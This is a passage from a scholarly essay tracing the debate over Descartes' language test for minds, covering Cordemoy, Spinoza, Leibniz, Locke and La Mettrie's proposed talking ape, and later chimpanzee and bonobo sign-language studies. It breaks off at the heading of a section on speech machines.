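Descartes' claim about animals is a universal negative, but it rested on limited observations. Nearly all the animals he describes as communicating are tame or trained, such as dogs, horses and magpies, and he describes how they deal with people. When he turns to wild animals, he is plainly relying on what others had told him, as when he mentions the order that monkeys observe in fighting, "if it is true that they observe any". Newman cites a letter of 1645, probably also to Newcastle, in which Descartes says that he began a treatise on animals more than fifteen years earlier but could not finish it because he had not had the opportunity to make many of the essential observations.

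Descartes rejects the view of some ancient writers that animals talk among themselves but we fail to understand them. He argues in the *Discourse* that since animals have many organs like ours, they could make themselves understood to us as easily as to one another. He adds in a letter to Newcastle that dogs express their passions to us, and would express their thoughts too if they had any.

This argument has some force for dogs, because people live with them and pay attention to them, but much less for cranes and wild monkeys. Descartes says that one learns a deaf person's signs by being regularly in their company and having the time to learn. Nobody in the 1640s had given that much time to a troop of monkeys, and a stranger who watched deaf people for an afternoon might also have seen only waving. By Descartes' own account, failing to understand a set of signs is poor evidence that they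 mean nothing unless someone has spent a long time trying to learn them.

Descartes' evidence about deaf people also appears to be second-hand. He names no deaf person, reports no exchange of signs, and does not say how he knows that they invent their signs rather than learn them from their families. He could be vague about this because his argument needed only some deaf people to make their thoughts understood, which families with a deaf member could confirm. His claim that no animal does so required far more observation.

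Later researchers, including David Premack, ran experiments meant to show that animals can produce stimulus-free signs, which are signs not fixed by the animal's surroundings or bodily state. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who translated the letters, surveyed these experiments. Newman comments that the survey shows how hard it is to establish that animals can do this. A sceptic can nearly always suggest some reward or cue that the experimenters missed, just as Descartes suggested the titbit.

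### The parrot that kept chickens

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke repeats a story that the diplomat Sir William Temple had heard from Prince Maurice of Nassau, who had governed the Dutch colony in Brazil. The prince had sent for an old parrot that was said to answer questions like a reasonable creature. He asked it where it came from, who owned it and what it did there, and it told him that it looked after the chickens. When he laughed, it said it knew how to do this very well, and clucked. The parrot spoke Brazilian, which the prince did not understand, so he used two interpreters. He questioned them separately, and their accounts agreed.

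If the story is true, the parrot did what Descartes said no animal had ever done. Its answers fitted the questions and do not seem to have expressed hope of a treat. The prince took some care over the translation, but less to rule out the possibility that someone had trained the bird to give these few answers. A handful of common questions would not have revealed such training.

Locke uses the story to argue about the word "man", and his argument does not require it to be true. He notes that both the prince and Temple went on calling the creature a parrot, and says that anyone who heard a parrot reason and philosophise would think it "a very intelligent rational parrot". For Locke, conversation would show that the creature was rational without showing that it was human. Descartes had not separated the two in the *Discourse*, where he offers his tests as ways of telling who is a real man.

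Locke agrees with Descartes about ordinary parrots. Later in the *Essay* he says that nature gave us organs fit for making articulate sounds, but that these were not enough to produce language, since parrots and several other birds can learn to make such sounds distinctly and are still not capable of language. A speaker must also be able to use the sounds as signs of ideas in the speaker's own mind. Prince Maurice's interpreters could agree about what the parrot had said, but the prince would have had to keep questioning it to find out whether its words stood for any ideas.

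## Cordemoy's extension and the doubts of Spinoza, Leibniz and Locke

Descartes died in 1650, and the philosophers who took up his argument over the next fifty years added almost no new observations to it. They argued from principle, about what a body can do by itself and what sort of thing can think. Its most thorough defender was Géraud de Cordemoy (1626–1684), a Paris lawyer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Géraud de Cordemoy*, Molière modelled the Master of Philosophy in *Le Bourgeois gentilhomme* on him. (In the play, the Master solemnly teaches his pupil how the mouth moves to pronounce the vowels.)

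In 1666 Cordemoy published a book on how to tell the work of one's own soul from that of one's body. In its sequel, the *Discours physique de la parole* (1668), he asks how we can know that other people have souls. The sequel came out in English as *A Philosophical Discourse Concerning Speech, Conformable to the Cartesian Principles*.

### Starting from one's own case

In the *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes assumes that other people exist and asks how we could tell a machine in human shape from a person. Cordemoy writes as if he did not know that other people exist. He admits a strong inclination to believe that the bodies around him that resemble his own have souls, but he resists it until he finds signs that leave no room for doubt. He reasons that if those bodies do only what his own could do without a soul, he must conclude that they have none.

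This rule discounts most of what people do, because Cordemoy shared Descartes' high estimate of what the body can do on its own. Other bodies see, hear, eat, sleep, breathe and walk. They also seek good air, avoid extremes of heat and cold, run from things that could destroy them and approach things that do them good. Cordemoy admits that they seem to do this with the same discernment he finds in himself. But he has already concluded that the arrangement of his organs causes these actions in him, so the arrangement of theirs could cause the same actions in them.

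He then turns to a kind of action that plays no part in Descartes' two tests. Some of these bodies leave the food and shelter they need and run to places where they are almost certain to die. Cordemoy thinks that organs steer a body towards whatever preserves it, so something else must be steering these bodies. He knows that his own will can go against his body's inclinations, and he concludes that they have a will too. He calls this a reasonable presumption, but it is only a presumption, because a moth flies into a candle, and a machine whose organs suited one place could wreck itself in another without any will to do so.

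Speech persuades Cordemoy much more. He grants that a machine might utter words, but supposes that the parts distributing its air and opening its pipes would work in a fixed order, so that whenever it pronounced the first word, the usual words would have to follow for as long as the air lasted. The words he hears from bodies like his own almost never come in the same sequence twice. They are also the words he would use to express his own thoughts, and they respond to the meaning of what he has said.

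Cordemoy's talking engine works like a barrel organ that plays words instead of notes. Descartes had already granted that a better machine was possible, one whose words depend on where someone touches it. A varied sequence of words therefore cannot show that a soul is at work, so Cordemoy's case depends almost entirely on the words being appropriate.

### Echoes, parrots and changing what words mean

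Cordemoy goes further, because he has resolved to accept only what is evident. He examines everything that makes a sound to see how much of speech a body can produce. Muscles in the chest push air through the larynx, other muscles narrow or widen the passage, and the tongue, teeth and lips shape the sound into words. He supposes that the nerves of the ear and the larynx are closely connected, so that a sound that shakes the brain sends spirits to the throat muscles and disposes them to make the same sound. With enough repetition, they do it easily. This explains how a parrot learns a phrase, and it means that we need no soul to pronounce words.

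A rock that returns an echo does less than a parrot, since it only sends back the air as a wall sends back a ball. A parrot makes its own voice and can repeat words that nobody is now saying. Yet Cordemoy thinks the parrot imitates people less well than the rock in one respect, because an echo always returns what someone has just said, while the parrot's words come out regardless of it. He concludes that to speak is not to repeat the words one has heard but "to utter others to their purpose". This would not have satisfied Henry More, since his parrot knew when to beg.

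Cordemoy next describes a test that Descartes had not mentioned. He finds that he can agree with some of these bodies to give a word a meaning other than its common one, and that afterwards only those who joined in the agreement seem to understand him. Such an agreement presupposes reason in everyone who makes it. The test is a good one because no stock of replies prepared in advance could fit a newly invented code. It is not conclusive, however, because Descartes' soulless bodies can also learn. His dog came to connect a violin with a whipping, so a body might well learn to connect an old word with a new thing. It would be much harder for it to keep using the word properly in new sentences.

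Smiles, frowns and cries are less useful to Cordemoy because they follow the state of the body, so a soulless body could have them too, and because people can fake them. He looks instead for signs that are unrelated to the speaker's bodily state or survival, that agree with the signs he would use himself, and that continue through a long connected exchange. They should also give him new ideas about the subject he was thinking about. He says he has made many thousands of such trials, and even found that some of the bodies he tested were trying to deceive him after showing that they understood him. He takes deceit as confirmation that they think, because a liar has thoughts and can separate them from the signs that usually go with them.

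### From exposing machines to proving minds

Descartes introduced his tests as ways to catch out a machine. For that purpose only failure needs to be informative, and a creature that passed might still be something other than a person. Cordemoy wants to learn something from success. If he finds by every experiment he can make that other bodies use speech as he does, he will have "infallible reason to believe that they have a soul". Descartes had claimed something similar in his letters when he called speech the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body, but Cordemoy makes a whole proof of it. The proof has three steps:

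1. A body without a mind cannot reply aptly to whatever people say to it.
2. So whatever does reply aptly must think.
3. Whatever thinks has an immaterial soul.

Cordemoy goes too far in saying "infallible", since he supports his claim that a body could not produce apt words with little more than his talking engine. Thousands of successful conversations make it very hard to believe that a body's words are apt by luck, but they are weaker evidence that a body could not produce apt words by some mechanism Cordemoy had never imagined.

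Cordemoy's account of causes makes his proof odder still, because he was one of the first to argue for occasionalism, the doctrine that God is the only true cause of what happens in the world. On this view, my decision to say good morning is only the occasion on which God moves my tongue. Cordemoy holds that true speech needs a voice, which comes from the body, and a meaning, which comes from the soul. He compares the union of body and soul with the way people attach words to thoughts that the words do not resemble, and says that God could just as well attach certain motions of a body to certain thoughts. My neighbour's words are then evidence of his thoughts only because God keeps to the arrangement.

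Antoine Arnauld, a critic of the *Meditations*, had taken a different approach to speech a few years earlier. He was the main author of the Port-Royal *General and Rational Grammar* (1660), which Claude Lancelot "edited", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic*. The *Grammar* calls marvelous the invention that lets people compose, from twenty-five or thirty sounds, an endless variety of words that do not resemble our thoughts but reveal them to others. It counts this use of speech among the greatest proofs of reason.

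Twenty-five sounds make nearly ten million different strings of five, though nobody could pronounce most of them. This helps Cordemoy, because speakers who can draw on so many combinations have no reason to fall into a fixed order. But it also undermines Descartes' premise that each action needs its own disposition of organs. A mouth needs one position for each sound, not for each word, so a few parts that combine freely can replace millions of separate dispositions.

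The historian Leonora Cohen Rosenfield, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that Cordemoy developed the argument from speech so fully that later authors gave it little attention, as if he had had the last word. Spinoza, Leibniz and Locke, who were not Cartesians, each rejected a step he relied on, though none was replying to him.

### Spinoza on what a body can do

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) held that no one could say what bodies cannot do. In the second proposition of Part III of his *Ethics* (1677), he states that the body cannot make the mind think and the mind cannot make the body move or rest. He expected readers to find this unbelievable because they feel certain that their minds direct their actions and speech. He answers them in a long note, or scholium, most of which appears in *The Reading Selection from The Ethics*.

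Spinoza writes that nobody has yet determined what a body can do by the laws of nature alone, because nobody knows its mechanism well enough to explain all its functions. He adds that animals do many things that far surpass human cleverness, and that sleepwalkers do things they would not dare to do awake. In his view, people who say that the mind moves the body cannot explain how it does so or how much motion it can impart. He considers the objection that nobody could deduce buildings and pictures from the laws of matter, and that a human body could never build a temple without a mind to guide it. He replies that the objectors do not know the limits of the body's power, and that the human body is far more intricate than anything people have made.

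Descartes had also complained that people attribute our movements to the soul because they know so little anatomy. He made an exception for apt speech and for action that suits every occasion, but Spinoza saw no reason for one.

Spinoza also discusses speech directly, in reply to people who say experience shows that the mind decides whether we speak or keep silent. He answers that the world would be much happier if people were as able to keep silent as to speak, but they control nothing less easily than their tongues. A drunk man believes that he freely says things he later wishes he had kept to himself, and the delirious, the talkative and children are under the same illusion. When we dream that we are speaking, we believe that we do so by a free decision, yet either we say nothing or the body produces the speech spontaneously. Spinoza thinks it would be foolish to say that the mind has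 two sorts of decision, one illusory and the other free, and concludes that people who believe they speak by free decision are dreaming with their eyes open.

None of Spinoza's cases shows a body passing the language test without thought. Descartes already accepted that a sleepwalker's body might swim a river, and that some talk is mere habit. Spinoza mentions no sleeper who could discuss the price of grain and then answer an objection. The drunk man can do that, but his lack of self-control does not show that he has no thoughts, and Descartes counted even the talk of the insane as a sign of mind. The dream shows only that words can come without a decision. Spinoza's remaining argument is that we don't know everything bodies can do. This is a good answer to Cordemoy's "infallible" but a weaker one to Descartes' moral impossibility. I don't need to know exactly how high people can jump to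 be certain that nobody will ever jump over a cathedral. But I have seen many people jump, and Descartes had seen only a few simple machines.

Spinoza held that a mental decision and the corresponding state of the body are one and the same thing, which we can describe in terms of thought or of motion and rest. Anything that talks therefore also thinks, but so does anything that digests, since every state of a body has its counterpart in thought. He says in Part II of the *Ethics* that all things are animate, though in different degrees. If he is right, speech might still show what kind of mind a body has, but we would not need it to show that the body has one.

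### Leibniz and Caesar's body

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher and mathematician, asserted that bodies produce all speech mechanically. In 1695 he published his system of pre-established harmony, which he explained by comparing soul and body to two clocks that always agree. The clocks might be connected, someone might keep adjusting them, or each might be made so well that it keeps perfect time by itself. Leibniz could not see how anything would pass between a body and a soul, and he thought that constant adjustment by God, the occasionalist view, would be a perpetual miracle. He therefore held that God made every soul and body so that each follows its own laws and the two always match. When a person thinks that it is late and says so, the soul has the thought and the body says the words, but neither affects the other.

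Pierre Bayle (1647–1706), the French philosopher, examined this theory in his *Historical and Critical Dictionary*, in the article on Jerome Rorarius, who had argued that animals use reason better than we do. In the second edition, of 1702, Bayle applied the theory to Julius Caesar. If Leibniz was right, Bayle argued, God could have annihilated Caesar's soul the day after creating it, and Caesar's body would still have gone to the Senate at the proper time and uttered the same words. Bayle thought this incredible. Leibniz wrote in his notes that there was nothing strange about it, since God could make an automaton that resembled a servant and did a servant's work for a long time, and Caesar's body differed from such an automaton only in degree. *Leibniz's exchange of views with Bayle* (2017) is Bennett's English version of their dispute.

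Leibniz defended this by starting with simple machines and moving to more complex ones, most fully in a reply that appeared only in 1716. A human craftsman, he argued, could certainly make a machine that walked around a town for a time and turned at the corners of certain streets. A better but still limited mind could foresee and avoid many more obstacles. If the world consisted of a finite number of atoms obeying mechanical laws, as some people thought, a finite mind could be powerful enough to predict everything that would happen in a given period and to build a body that simulated a man. Leibniz did not believe the world was finite in this way, but he thought that God, who knows everything that will happen, could allow for all of it.

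This reasoning goes against the third step of Descartes' action test, that no machine could contain enough organs for all the situations of life. Leibniz replies in effect that a proportionately greater maker could provide for any finite number of situations. Bayle had raised a difficulty close to Descartes'. He could not believe that the motions of the human body, which has an almost infinite number of parts and which other bodies constantly batter, would never fall out of step with the soul. Leibniz answered that extreme cases only increase our wonder at God's skill, and that Bayle had given no reason to call such agreement impossible. He added that people reject automata of this kind as improbable, and that a Cartesian would not deny that God could make one. This seems fair to Descartes, whose claim of moral impossibility sets no limit to God's power.

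In these examples, the maker's foresight produces what Descartes attributed to reason. The walking machine takes the right route because its maker knew the streets. A talking machine built on the same plan would have its replies ready because its maker knew what people were going to ask. Whether it would pass the language test depends on how we read "tout ce qui se dira". The French is a plain future, "all that will be said", and the machine could satisfy that. Massey's translation has "all that might be said", and a machine prepared only for the questions people will ask could fail to answer one they might have asked. Nobody could expose this failure, though, because its maker would have foreseen every question anyone actually asked. Its apt replies would still be the work of its maker's mind.

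Leibniz says that even our most abstract reasoning uses letters and other symbols, and that something in the body corresponds to these. A body could therefore go through all the motions of explaining a proof. He concludes that nothing in a person's outward behaviour could refute the materialists, who say that people are only bodies. He also notes that some writers had objected to the Cartesians that their way of proving animals to be automata would equally justify someone in saying that all other people are automata. Leibniz accepts this, and says that it is exactly what he needs for the half of his theory that concerns bodies.

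Leibniz disagrees with the materialists about the soul. Each of us is conscious of an "I" that is aware of what happens in the body, and he holds that shapes and motions cannot explain perception. He concludes that each of us has an indivisible, immaterial substance, and that we have reason to believe other people do too. So he rejects Cordemoy's first step, that bodies alone cannot reply aptly, but accepts the third, that thinking requires an immaterial soul.

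Leibniz thus relies on the inclination that Cordemoy had decided to resist. I know my own mind from the inside and infer that everyone like me has one too. This is reasonable, but speech has no special role in it, since other people also have eyes and hands like mine. Dogs have eyes too, and Descartes had told More that such likenesses do not prove that animals think. Leibniz let the likeness count, and gave every animal an immaterial soul with perceptions and memory, but no reason.

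Leibniz used animals' behaviour to argue that they lack reason. He says memory can explain all of it, since an animal expects what followed last time to follow again, and there is no evidence that any animal can master a science that proves its conclusions. But he also holds that bodies act without help from souls, so a dog's behaviour is evidence about its soul only if soul and body agree. Speech is a sign of thought on the same condition, and hearing more speech cannot establish that the condition holds. Similarly, I can use one clock to learn what another shows only if I already know that they keep the same time.

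### Locke on matter that thinks

John Locke did not question the connection between apt speech and thought, and was ready to call a philosophising parrot rational. In Book IV of the *Essay*, he says that we have ideas of matter and thinking but may never know "whether any mere material being thinks or no". Without revelation, he argues, we cannot discover by contemplating our own ideas whether God has given some suitably arranged matter the power to perceive and think, or has joined an immaterial thinking substance to it. He compares this to geometry, where we have the ideas of a circle, a square and equality but may never find a circle equal to a square.

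The doubt applies to Cordemoy's third step. Descartes thought he could tell from the ideas of mind and body that the two were different things, so anything that thinks must be, or have, a mind that is not a body. Locke replies that these ideas do not tell us enough. He finds it no harder to conceive that God could add a power of thinking to matter than that God could add to it a second substance with that power, since we do not know what thinking consists in.

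This is a claim about what we can know, but Locke's readers often made it stronger. Bayle names him among the metaphysicians who held that a suitably structured portion of matter could think, which leaves out Locke's caution. Locke also denied that arranging matter was enough. Later in Book IV he argues that matter and motion could never produce thought by themselves, so God would have to give matter the power to think.

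Leibniz disagreed with Bayle about a great deal, but in his notes on Bayle's article he agrees that if matter can have mental states, we lose the natural proof that our souls are immortal. Locke was less worried, because he thought that morality and religion did not depend on philosophical proofs that the soul is immaterial. The question mattered more to Descartes, who had used the difference between people and animals to support the belief in immortality. If Locke is right, I could still be sure from a good conversation that my neighbour thinks, but I could not learn from it whether he will survive his death.

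The language test would also no longer separate people from machines. If God had given some arrangement of wheels and springs the power to think, and it talked as well as we do, it would pass the test because it had thoughts to express. Descartes would be right to infer thought from speech, but wrong that no machine could ever use words as we do. Leibniz's doubt instead undermines the inference. A body that talked perfectly might have no thoughts, so speech would not prove the presence of a mind even if every actual speaker had an immaterial soul.

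Someone who accepted both doubts could not tell whether a machine that answered every question aptly was like Leibniz's servant, which knows nothing of what it does, or like Locke's thinking matter. This did not trouble the eighteenth-century materialist La Mettrie, because he thought human beings were already talking machines.

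## La Mettrie's proposed experiment and the talking machines

Julien Offray de La Mettrie (1709–1751), a French army doctor, became a materialist after a fever on campaign at Freiburg convinced him that thinking depends on how the body's machinery is running. Frederick the Great of Prussia, who later gave him refuge, tells the story in a eulogy included in the 1912 English edition of La Mettrie's *Man a Machine*. La Mettrie published his idea in *The Natural History of the Soul*, and the outcry helped drive him from France to Leiden, where he wrote *Man a Machine*. It came out anonymously at the turn of 1747–48, according to *Von Descartes’ Tier-Maschinen zu La Mettries beseelten Organismen*, the introduction to a German translation of one of his later works. Calvinist, Catholic and Lutheran clergy united against him, and in February 1748 he moved to Berlin.

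La Mettrie, in *Man a Machine*, praises Descartes as the first to prove completely that animals are pure machines. He thinks Descartes' talk of two substances was only a ruse to get theologians to accept this claim without noticing that it applied to people too. La Mettrie offers no evidence of a ruse, and Descartes defended the difference between people and animals just as firmly in his letters.

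The philosopher Charles Wolfe warns against reading La Mettrie's man-machine as simply Descartes' beast-machine extended to human beings. The two men meant different things by "machine". Descartes' animals move without awareness, while La Mettrie holds that a machine can feel, think and tell good from bad. In 1750 La Mettrie published *Les Animaux plus que machines* (Animals More than Machines).

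### Amman's pupils and the ape

La Mettrie observes that some animals learn to speak and sing, while the ape shows more intelligence but cannot learn music. He suspects a defect in its organs of speech and asks whether training could overcome it. His model is Johann Conrad Amman, who had taught people born deaf to speak.

Amman set out his method in *Surdus Loquens* (1692) and, at greater length, in *De Loquela* (1700). Arnaud (2022), in *Speaking Machines, the Trial of Articulation, and Deaf Education in Modern France*, quotes La Mettrie's account of the method. The pupils repeated words over and over, which made their throats tremble, and they felt this through the Eustachian tube, which joins the throat to the ear. This taught them to tell when they were making a sound, and with practice their harsh voices softened. They also learned by sight. La Mettrie says that Amman "discovered ears"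 in his pupils' eyes, and wants the ape to imitate the motions of pronunciation as they did. Claude-François Deschamps de Champloiseau, a priest who developed the method in the 1770s, described how to place the lips, cheeks, palate and tongue for each sound and how much air to breathe out.

For his experiment, La Mettrie would choose a large ape, neither too young nor, like most of those brought to Europe, too old. It should have the most intelligent face he could find and live up to that look "in a thousand little ways". He would then send it to Amman's school, or to another teacher as skilled.

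He gives several reasons for expecting success:

- No other known animal resembles us so closely, inside and out.
- Apes can see and hear, so they start with an advantage over Amman's pupils.
- They understand the signs people make to them and are good at imitating.
- Nobody has done an experiment that proves the project impossible.

He adds that discoveries often look absurd beforehand, and that nobody would have believed an animal could reproduce by dividing until Abraham Trembley found that the polyp, a small water creature, does so. La Mettrie also cites Sir William Temple's conversing parrot, though he presents Locke as more certain of the story than Locke was.

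La Mettrie's last reason is a fair answer to Descartes' argument from the silence of animals, since nobody had yet given an ape lessons like Amman's. The comparison with Amman's pupils is weaker, because an ape does not have a human brain.

### What he keeps and what he denies

Descartes thinks words express thoughts the speaker already has, whereas La Mettrie thinks words make most thinking possible. Before language, he says, people saw shapes and colours without being able to distinguish them, like a child looking vaguely at bits of straw or wood. If someone labels one piece 1 and another 2, the child can count them, and can then learn all of arithmetic. He therefore thinks that Amman gave his pupils ideas and intelligence, "or in a word, a soul which they would never have had".

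His argument about the ape has four steps:

1. Apes do not talk because of some defect in their organs and because nobody has taught them.
2. Training could overcome both obstacles.
3. An ape that learned to pronounce a language would come to know it, and would then think as we do.
4. The training would have added nothing immaterial, so speech and thought need only a suitably organised and educated body.

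This differs from the earlier doubts about the Cartesian proof. Leibniz had denied that apt speech shows that thought moves the speaker's body, whereas La Mettrie keeps the connection between speech and thought and makes it closer. Locke had allowed that God might add thinking to matter, but La Mettrie thinks this is the wrong way to put the question. Asking whether matter in itself can think, he says, is like asking whether matter can tell the time. Brass can do so only when it is made into a clock. He likewise treats thought as a property of organised matter, on a par with electricity or the power of motion.

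The first three steps are predictions that an experiment could check. The fourth would not follow even if the ape learned to speak well. Descartes could say that its speech revealed a rational soul, since he took speech as the sign of one. He would then have to suppose either that God had joined a soul to the ape during its lessons or that apes had always had immortal souls without showing it. A successful lesson would therefore refute what he said about animals and make his theory of the soul harder to defend, but it would not show that no such soul exists. If the ape failed to learn, La Mettrie could attribute the failure to its brain or its teacher.

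Most of *Man a Machine* consists of medical evidence that the mind varies with the body. Opium makes a wretched man happy. A Swiss bailiff was an indulgent judge when he fasted, but after a large dinner he could have sent an innocent man to the gallows. Some patients can hear but cannot say what they hear, and others hear nothing and recount their dreams mechanically. This evidence shows that thought and speech depend on the body, but not that they depend on nothing else. La Mettrie himself notes that Descartes said medicine alone could change people's minds and morals.

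### Gunderson on the organs of speech

Descartes' argument from parrots assumes that animals' vocal faculties are physically parallel to ours. La Mettrie traces the difference in speech to slight physical variations, and Gunderson points out that this in effect challenges the assumption on which Descartes' case for a non-mechanical explanation rests. Gunderson thinks La Mettrie never realised this because he had not fully grasped how Descartes built the argument.

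The challenge is a good one, and La Mettrie supported it by comparing brains, which Descartes had not done for the parrot. Relying on anatomists such as Thomas Willis, he reports that the human brain is the largest and most convoluted in proportion to its mass, followed by those of the monkey, the beaver, the elephant and the dog. He adds that a difference too small for any anatomist to find, "a tiny fiber", would have made an idiot of Erasmus. If so, two animals could look alike when dissected and still differ greatly in what they can do. But this also weakens his own case for the ape, which rests on its physical resemblance to us.

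La Mettrie also needs to say which organ prevents apes from speaking. Descartes had cited the signs that deaf people invent, and these are evidence against blaming the throat. La Mettrie says that apes understand our signs perfectly, so if only their throats prevented them from speaking, it is hard to see why they do not already sign back to us. He could reply that nobody has taught them to, but then he needed an experiment that taught apes to sign, and his emphasis on pronunciation made the test harder than necessary.

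### Pronouncing and understanding

La Mettrie expects that an ape taught to pronounce a language would "consequently" know it. Gunderson notes that La Mettrie has in mind an ability like that of Temple's parrot, which answered questions, and not mimicry. La Mettrie still has to explain how practice in making sounds could lead to conversation.

La Mettrie explains word learning as an association between sounds and things. A pupil hears a word, or feels it in the throat, while looking at the object it stands for, and the two leave connected traces in the brain. Repetition strengthens the connection until the word calls the object to mind. Arnaud describes this as treating the voice as an instrument of thought, because La Mettrie held that articulating words helps to form ideas.

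Pierre Desloges, a Paris bookbinder who had lost his hearing to smallpox at the age of seven, rejected this approach in a 1779 essay replying to Deschamps, who nevertheless printed it with his own course. Desloges argued that repeating sounds mechanically gave deaf people no access to meaning. He wrote that teachers who suppressed signs could only turn their deaf pupils into "speaking machines". He had learned sign language at twenty-seven from a deaf Italian servant, and thought that deaf people who signed among themselves were constantly observing and analysing the world.

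Desloges knew deaf people far better than Descartes or La Mettrie did, and on the facts he sided with Descartes, reporting that his friends had thoughts and expressed them without having learned to pronounce anything. His testimony counts against La Mettrie's claim that Amman's pupils got their souls from speech lessons, though it does not support an immaterial soul. Pupils' experience of speech lessons was mixed. Two deaf pupils of Jacob Rodrigue Péreire, another teacher of speech, wrote favourably about learning to talk. The mathematician Jean de Castillon reported that one of Péreire's pupils began to pronounce words badly as soon as the lessons stopped.

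### What a talking animal would talk about

Before La Mettrie wrote, the priest Guillaume Bougeant had taken a position between La Mettrie's and Descartes' in a 1739 book on the language of animals. He maintained that animals speak and understand one another as well as we do, and sometimes better, and that they respond to signals, show their feelings by outward signs and work together. But he thought they speak only about their passions and what they need to survive. In his view, they have no abstract ideas, are not curious about things that are of no use to them, and cannot compose a phrase as we do.

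The linguist Noam Chomsky discusses Bougeant in *Cartesian Linguistics* (2009). In the simplified version of his argument in Superphysics' *La Mettrie and Bougeant*, Chomsky concludes that Bougeant tried to refute the Cartesians but confirmed their view, because they thought a mechanism could produce a language limited to passions. Chomsky is right about the behaviour, since Descartes also granted that animals express their passions. But Bougeant, like Henry More, thought that animals have knowledge of the material objects around them, which Descartes denied. Someone who thinks that a dog knows where its food is can accept everything Descartes observed about dogs and still reject the beast-machine doctrine.

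Descartes would expect La Mettrie's ape to learn only tricks, while La Mettrie expects it to become "a little gentleman". If Bougeant is right, the ape might understand signs but use them only to ask for things it wanted.

### The apes that learned signs

Psychologists began teaching chimpanzees American Sign Language in the 1960s. Sankey (2010), in *Descartes's Language Test and Ape Language Research*, reviews three of the best-known cases. Allen and Beatrix Gardner, at the University of Nevada, raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, as though she were a deaf child, using only signs in front of her. They counted a sign as reliable once three observers had seen her use it on fifteen consecutive days. In some tests, one experimenter showed Washoe an object, and she named it to a second experimenter who could not see it. According to Roger Fouts, who worked with her for decades, she used 132 signs reliably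 by the age of five.

Washoe's teachers worried that she might be picking up cues from them without understanding the signs, as the horse Clever Hans had done when he seemed to do arithmetic. Fouts therefore limited human signing around Loulis, a young male she had adopted. Loulis learned signs from Washoe, who sometimes moulded his hands into the right shape. This showed that apes could pass signs on without human teachers. It did not establish what the signs meant to Loulis, who could have copied them because they got results.

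Herbert Terrace of Columbia University wanted to know whether a chimpanzee could combine signs grammatically. Between 1973 and 1977 his team taught 125 signs to a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. Over one two-year period, observers recorded more than 20,000 sequences of several signs. At first some of them looked like simple sentences. Closer analysis was less encouraging:

- Nim's vocabulary grew but his utterances did not, and averaged between 1.1 and 1.6 signs.
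- His longest utterance ran to sixteen signs but used only five different ones, in a repeated request for an orange.
- Only about a tenth of his signing was spontaneous. The rest followed a teacher's signs, and nearly 40% of that copied them wholly or in part.
- About half the time, he began signing before his teacher had finished.

Terrace then studied film of Washoe and argued that she imitated her teachers as much as Nim did. Sankey suggests that Nim used signs to get things he wanted. If so, he signed for the same reason that Descartes' magpie spoke.

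The third case is more favourable to La Mettrie. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh tried to teach a bonobo called Matata to use a keyboard of symbols that do not look like what they stand for. After two years Matata had a limited grasp of six of them. Her adopted son Kanzi, who had only watched, began using the keyboard unprompted as soon as she was away. On his first morning without her he pressed the keys for "apple" and "chase", picked up an apple, looked at Savage-Rumbaugh and ran off so that she would chase him. He also came to understand some spoken English. Tests when he was still young indicated that he knew 150 words, and he would turn off the lights when he heard someone mention doing so. The psychologist Patricia Greenfield found rules in the way he combined symbols, but they were so simple that she and Savage-Rumbaugh called them a "protogrammar".

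Sankey remains agnostic about whether any of these apes acquired a language, but he suggests that Washoe and Kanzi might pass Descartes' test. They reportedly used signs in new circumstances and new combinations, so their signs were not set responses to fixed stimuli. This seems too generous. Descartes asked for answers to the sense of everything people say, and flexible use of a few hundred signs falls far short of that. In his letters he also excluded signs that express a passion, which seems to cover Kanzi's unprompted requests for things he wanted, the evidence Sankey finds most telling that Kanzi understood the symbols. The light switch episode is better evidence against Descartes, because Kanzi responded to the meaning of a remark and apparently gained nothing by it. But he answered with an action, and an animal can learn to turn off a light on cue.

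Of the three predictions, Bougeant's fits these results best. This may be partly due to the teaching, since an ape whose lessons revolve around food and games has little reason to sign about anything else. The results count against the idea that apes do not talk only because of their throats, since the apes did not learn to converse even with signs and keyboards. But the results do not show whether the remaining obstacle is a feature of the ape's brain or the lack of an immaterial soul.

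Sankey also raises a dilemma for anyone who thinks that thought requires language. On that view, an ape that learned a language would acquire a mind by doing so. Sankey finds this hard to accept because animals already rear their young, avoid predators and deal with one another in ways that suggest they have minds. La Mettrie comes close to accepting this consequence when he says that speech gave Amman's pupils a soul, but he also says that apes understand what they see and hear before anyone teaches them to talk. Descartes does not face the dilemma because, as Sankey reads him, language is only evidence of thought, and a mind could exist before it had any words.

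### Another Prometheus

La Mettrie's second proposal uses a machine instead of an animal. The French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had built a mechanical duck and a mechanical flute player. La Mettrie says that the flute player took more skill than the duck and that a talking man would take still more, but that we should no longer consider such a machine impossible, especially in the hands of "another Prometheus". (In Greek myth, Prometheus made the first people out of clay.) Arnaud writes that La Mettrie considered the question solved by the flute player, but La Mettrie is more cautious and leaves the talking man to some future inventor.

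La Mettrie's proposal rests on his view that creatures differ only in how complicated they are. A person is to an ape, he says, as Christiaan Huygens' planetary clock is to an ordinary watch, and the planetary clock only needed more wheels and springs. But Descartes had argued that no machine could have enough parts for all the situations of life. Adding parts does not answer this argument unless someone can say how many are enough or show how the same parts could serve in many situations.

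La Mettrie moves from the duck to the flute player to a talking man without distinguishing a machine that recites a speech from one that converses. A reciting machine would be a more elaborate version of the flute player, which succeeds if it plays its tune, whatever the audience does. A conversing machine would have to make each reply depend on what someone had just said, and only this kind of talking man would trouble Descartes.

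A mechanical talking man would still be a better experiment than a talking ape in one respect, because its maker would know what was inside it. Gunderson makes a related point about computer programs. He argues that an act can be programmed and still be real, since a hypnotised man who stamps his foot really does stamp it. On his view, we have to examine the program to learn what the act requires, just as we learn from a clock that measuring time takes only springs and gears. If someone built a machine that answered aptly and could show how its parts produced each answer, Descartes could no longer say that apt speech needs a mind to select the words.

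He could still say that God had given the machine a soul. Gunderson discusses a remark by the philosopher Hilary Putnam on dualist arguments that would also imply that machines have souls, and thinks Putnam would count this implication against such an argument. People would likewise lose confidence in a proof of immortality if it also proved that gnats are immortal.

### Machines that made speech sounds

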